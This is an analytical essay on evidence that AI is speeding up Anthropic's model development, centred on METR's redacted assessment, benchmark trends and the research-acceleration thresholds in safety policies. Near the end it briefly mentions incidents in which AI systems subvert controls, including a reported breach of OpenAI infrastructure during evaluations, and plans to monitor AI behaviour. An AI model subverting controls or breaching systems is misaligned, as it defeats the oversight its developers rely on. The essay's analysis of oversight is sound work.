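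Anthropic calculates that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, ten times the 4 that its staff reported. If the pace rises as a fixed power of uplift, that implies an exponent of about 0.19. An uplift of 4 would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and the uplift of 2 that staff reported for the previous model would make it about 1.14 times as fast. On those assumptions, AI help explains only a small part of even the lowest slope ratio, 1.86. But the result depends on an exponent much lower than the 0.55 Kwa used for labour, and Anthropic doesn't publish the data behind its calculation. Its conclusion also doesn't rule out an AI-driven speedup smaller than a doubling.

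### An acceleration or one unusual model?

Shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the case that a feedback loop had begun. On Anthropic's index, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. The combined revenue of frontier labs grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Chip rental prices, which normally fall by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months, as one might expect if better models were making each chip more valuable.

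Each of these has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth sped up. Chip prices could have risen because coding agents had become popular. Mythos Preview was a single model, from a lab that had previously been behind on the ECI. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was much larger. A lab can make one unusually large increase in training compute, but it can't keep making increases that large at the same rate.

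Todd thought catching up or a large training run was a more plausible explanation than a feedback loop. He also doubted the fourfold uplift and cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. External estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but a commenter pointed out that these were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they aren't an independent measurement.

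He proposed watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the trend line for reasoning models and Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above it, both well within the normal scatter.

Anthropic's later system cards support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell back to the trend from before Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. If each model were speeding up work on the next, the gap should have grown. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by a similar margin, and Anthropic described the jump as "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

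The evidence for that description is limited. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview had two months earlier, which matches a pace of 14 points a year. Twice that pace would have produced 4.7 points. But each score has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points either way, and a later update to the benchmarks lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out of the difference, but two months is too short to distinguish the two paces. Mythos 5.1 provides some evidence against the faster pace, since it scored only 2.5 points more than Mythos 5 almost three months later. The results so far are better explained by one unusual model than by a compounding acceleration, but they don't rule out a modest speedup.

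### Whether "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal intervals. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be the same size as the step from 150 to 160. If it isn't, scores could rise twice as fast without models improving twice as fast.

Suppose the best model gains 10 points every year. We can convert its score to a new scale with the formula 100 × 2^((score − 130)/10):

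| Year | Original score | Yearly gain | New score | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 140 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 800 | 400 |

Progress is steady on the original scale, but its speed doubles every year on the new one. Both scales rank the models in the same order and can predict exactly the same benchmark results, so those results can't show which scale is right.

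The ECI assumes, for convenience, that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It therefore counts a rise from 12% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 88%. Time horizons also require a choice of scale. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, had a horizon of 289 minutes. That increase is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in minutes, but it is only about one doubling on the logarithmic scale that Epoch AI uses to look for acceleration.

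The best reply is that changing the scale can't easily remove a *sudden* break. If a new scale is a smooth function f of the old score x, the slope on the new scale is f′(x) times the slope on the old one. Just before and just after the break, x is the same, so f′(x) cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes. A sudden 1.85-fold acceleration is therefore 1.85-fold on every smooth scale. Removing it would require a scale with its own kink at about 127 points, where the best models were in April 2024.

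That would be a strange coincidence unless the tests changed at the same time as the models, which they may have. If benchmark designers responded to reasoning models with new tests of mathematics and multi-step problems, the index could have started to give more weight to what those models do best. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's. There are also too few models to establish that the break was sudden, since its date could fall anywhere in a 17-month range. Changing the scale could produce or remove a gradual acceleration over that period much more easily than a sudden one.

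Some comparisons avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out after it, and that is true on any scale that keeps the same order. We can also compare how long labs took to get from one score to another, which doesn't depend on how large a point is. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI took about eight and a half months to go from 150 points to about 162, and Anthropic, starting later, took about six and a half. Anthropic might have been faster because it used agents better, but OpenAI had also already shown that the improvement was possible.

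## METR's assessment of Anthropic and what outsiders can check

Benchmark scores for released models can't show how good a lab's unreleased models are, or why its progress has sped up. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Before METR published the assessment on November 5, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

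### What METR could see

METR wanted to know whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had begun to grow faster, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

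Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

The records included when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which helps because release dates can distort a trend. Suppose a lab finishes one model in January but releases it in June, then finishes a better one in June and releases it in July. Five months of progress would appear to have taken one month if measured by release dates.

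Parts of the process were less satisfactory. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### Evidence for the faster pace

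Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR says that a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not be surprising. Its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and results that a computer or a language model can grade. The baseline period starts at about the time Epoch AI's index began to rise faster, so the doubling would come on top of the 2024 acceleration.

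The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fits, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

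The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Different assumptions about difficulty produce most of the range in the second row, and METR says most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only trend more. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it is.

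Epoch AI's own index adds to the doubt, since it showed no new acceleration among the best reasoning models up to September 2026. The two results can both be right, because Epoch AI tracked the best released models from any lab, while METR tracked one company and included models nobody outside it could use. But the disagreement means the evidence for a doubling depends heavily on Anthropic's internal scores.

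### One jump or a steeper line

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits the scores well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, it is 1.69 times as steep.

Both descriptions fit because they can produce the same gain over a year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would give Anthropic about 28.5 points in a year. So would a one-off jump of 4 points combined with a pace 1.63 times the old one. Only results from later models could clearly distinguish the two, because the jump doesn't happen again.

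The unreleased models are the best evidence that Mythos was more than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models could fit the view that Mythos raised the level but not the pace, whereas the internal models rule it out. dprkay agrees that METR has rebutted that view. But two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, those two add less independent evidence than separate models would.

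dprkay's own guess is that the pace has only recently doubled and was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that a single straight line or a smooth curve might also be right. So dprkay's charts are a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 1.9, and a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic has sped up at all.

### Evidence that AI is the cause

METR's explanation for the faster pace is less certain than its finding that the pace rose. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. It describes the 80% as a guess with substantial uncertainty.

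Even if both figures are right, the progress multiplier is below 2. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, so the multiplier is about 1.7 (2/1.2). With METR's lower and upper figures for the pace, 1.3 and 3, the multiplier would be about 1.2 and 2.1 respectively. These multipliers are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

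After seeing Anthropic's internal figures, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, had suggested that unusually high compute might explain that model's jump, but outsiders had no reliable figures to test this. dprkay still wonders whether METR's statement rules out a single large increase in compute with Mythos, or only faster growth afterwards.

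Training compute is also different from compute for experiments. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the latter, and METR's public conclusion doesn't rule out that explanation. However, AI help might have led to some of the extra experiments.

The interviews support AI as a cause but also suggest other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

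In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work. The average answer was about 12 times, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Anthropic had earlier calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. By that calculation, an uplift of 12 would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is close to the multiplier of 1.7 above, but both figures rest on guesses, so the match may be a coincidence.

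### Bottlenecks and shorter forecasts

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how close METR thought any of the limits were.

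METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. The assessment is therefore mainly about people doing research with AI's help. Limits that don't matter when research moves at twice the old pace might still matter at ten times that pace.

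In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the doubling implies a much larger uplift. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with training compute. If they caused the whole doubling, algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the doubling and its cause, she uses 2 to 3.
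- Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter about equally, the uplift has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so roughly 4 to 9.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace after several months, the uplift may now have to be about 10.

She notes that this is close to the staff's estimate of 12. But the result is sensitive to the middle step. Anthropic's calculation implies that an uplift of 10 would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

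Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the help from AI keeps growing as models improve. She calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and says it points towards much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected. But METR's trend is a steeper straight line, which means a faster but steady pace rather than one that keeps doubling. AI's help could still be growing, as Cotra assumes, but the benchmark scores don't show that directly.

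Before the assessment, some researchers had expected a much smaller speedup. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast. The post's title adds that its author would "radically shorten" their timelines if AI were that useful. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's assessment therefore did not simply confirm what its team already believed.

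Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he had already expected something similar. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year. This depends on the remaining tasks being as easy to automate as those already automated. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work is the main argument against that assumption.

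### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR could freely share its overall conclusions, and it could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

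| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The pace has roughly doubled | A chart of AECI scores, including unreleased models | Other measures that METR found more informative |
| Training compute did not cause it | Anthropic's later statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations | The compute behind each model |
| AI caused most of the increase | Interview comments and the Slack polls | METR's main reasons |
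| No bottleneck was holding progress back | The conclusion itself | The analysis of each bottleneck |

Readers who doubt METR's conclusion about the pace can redraw the chart, as dprkay did, but they can't do the same for its conclusion about AI's role. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Full publication might therefore have led to a better-informed debate without settling the question.

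Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

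Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. He points out that OpenAI publishes detailed data about how its staff use agents, and that Google has begun to do the same. His criticism is fair as it applies to usage data. But METR asked how much AI speeds up the improvement of a lab's models, and it is less clear that OpenAI has been more open about that, because its usage records don't measure it.

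The need for secrecy also varies with the evidence. A description of a new training method could clearly help a competitor. The ratio of this year's rate of algorithmic progress to last year's would reveal much less, though rivals might learn from it that a large gain was possible. Anthropic could probably release more figures like this ratio without giving away its methods.

### The thresholds in safety policies

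Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, as current. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much "as one would see in two years at baseline".

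The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It also has to be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and it has to seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. Because AI doesn't have to cause all of the doubling, a progress multiplier of 1.7 could be enough.

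METR's estimate is therefore almost exactly at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

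In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra believes the later assessment shows a pace above the threshold.

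On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus (the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on observations of its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the declaration was about where the company's research is heading, not about that one model.

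Acting on expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. But forecasts are harder to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Reaching the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stopping. Zinner describes Anthropic's plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders will review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them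 unilaterally.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

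Doubling the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's second test but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI's lower level depends on how much help each researcher gets, which is closer to uplift than to the pace of progress. So one lab could report crossing a threshold for research acceleration while another, progressing just as fast, reported that it had not.

### What labs could report regularly

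In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and four colleagues, proposed metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The metrics are meant to measure how much of the research AI does, how fast it makes progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. No single metric is reliable enough by itself, so the paper recommends using several together.

| Proposed metric | What is public by December 2026 |
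|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Results from Anthropic and METR |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveys of their own staff, and METR's of technical workers |
| Randomised trials with people and AI | METR's trials, none of them on a frontier lab's research teams |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, which is only a partial substitute |
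| How researchers spend their time | Self-reports in Anthropic's 2025 survey |
| How well oversight caught past errors | Anthropic's retrospective test of its automated code reviewer |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | OpenAI's reports on individual incidents |
| Headcount, uses of compute, and capital's share of research spending | Mostly outside estimates; METR saw Anthropic's headcount and training compute |

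Labs have published much more about what AI can do and how useful staff find it than about the inputs that would help explain a faster pace, such as the number of research staff and the compute used for experiments. If a lab's pace of progress doubled while both of those inputs also doubled, the case that AI was responsible would be much weaker. Outsiders can see progress speed up, but without those figures they can't tell why.

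Oversight has received less attention too. Incident reports are useful, such as the one dprkay links to about a July breach of OpenAI's infrastructure during evaluations. But a few reports can't show whether incidents are becoming more common as agents do more work. To show that, a lab would have to count incidents consistently and publish how much work its agents did over the same period.

The authors suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for commercially sensitive metrics, such as the distribution of compute, and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. A lab could also show some figures only to auditors. METR's assessment was a version of that, but it happened only once, by invitation, at one company. Measuring a ratio the same way every quarter at several labs would be far more informative than refining the estimate of 1.9.

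### Incentives to exaggerate and to understate

When METR published its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Investors might pay more for a company whose models help it build better ones, since its lead could grow. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its researchers heavily use the coding agent it sells, so those usage records also work as advertising.

A prospectus also creates pressure in the other direction, because investors can sue if a company hides a serious risk. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention the threshold early. In the same filing, it warned that it might lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude did more of the work. Anthropic does not seem to have used the determination for publicity, since Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

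Safety claims can also help a lab compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads. He proposes laws that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens his argument for such laws, but it is also awkward for him, because METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace in the year he called for the industry to slow down.

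Labs also have strong reasons to understate progress. A high estimate may trigger duties under their own policies, attract regulators, or encourage competitors to spend more. In the clearest example of understatement, METR compared the two August reports and found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment, and Mowshowitz wants this too.

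We can't infer from either set of incentives which way a particular figure is wrong, so an outside assessment is valuable even with heavy redactions, provided the assessor is willing to disagree with the company. METR (2026) showed this willingness in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

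METR has an incentive to avoid criticising the labs, because it needs them to keep giving it access. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect this access.
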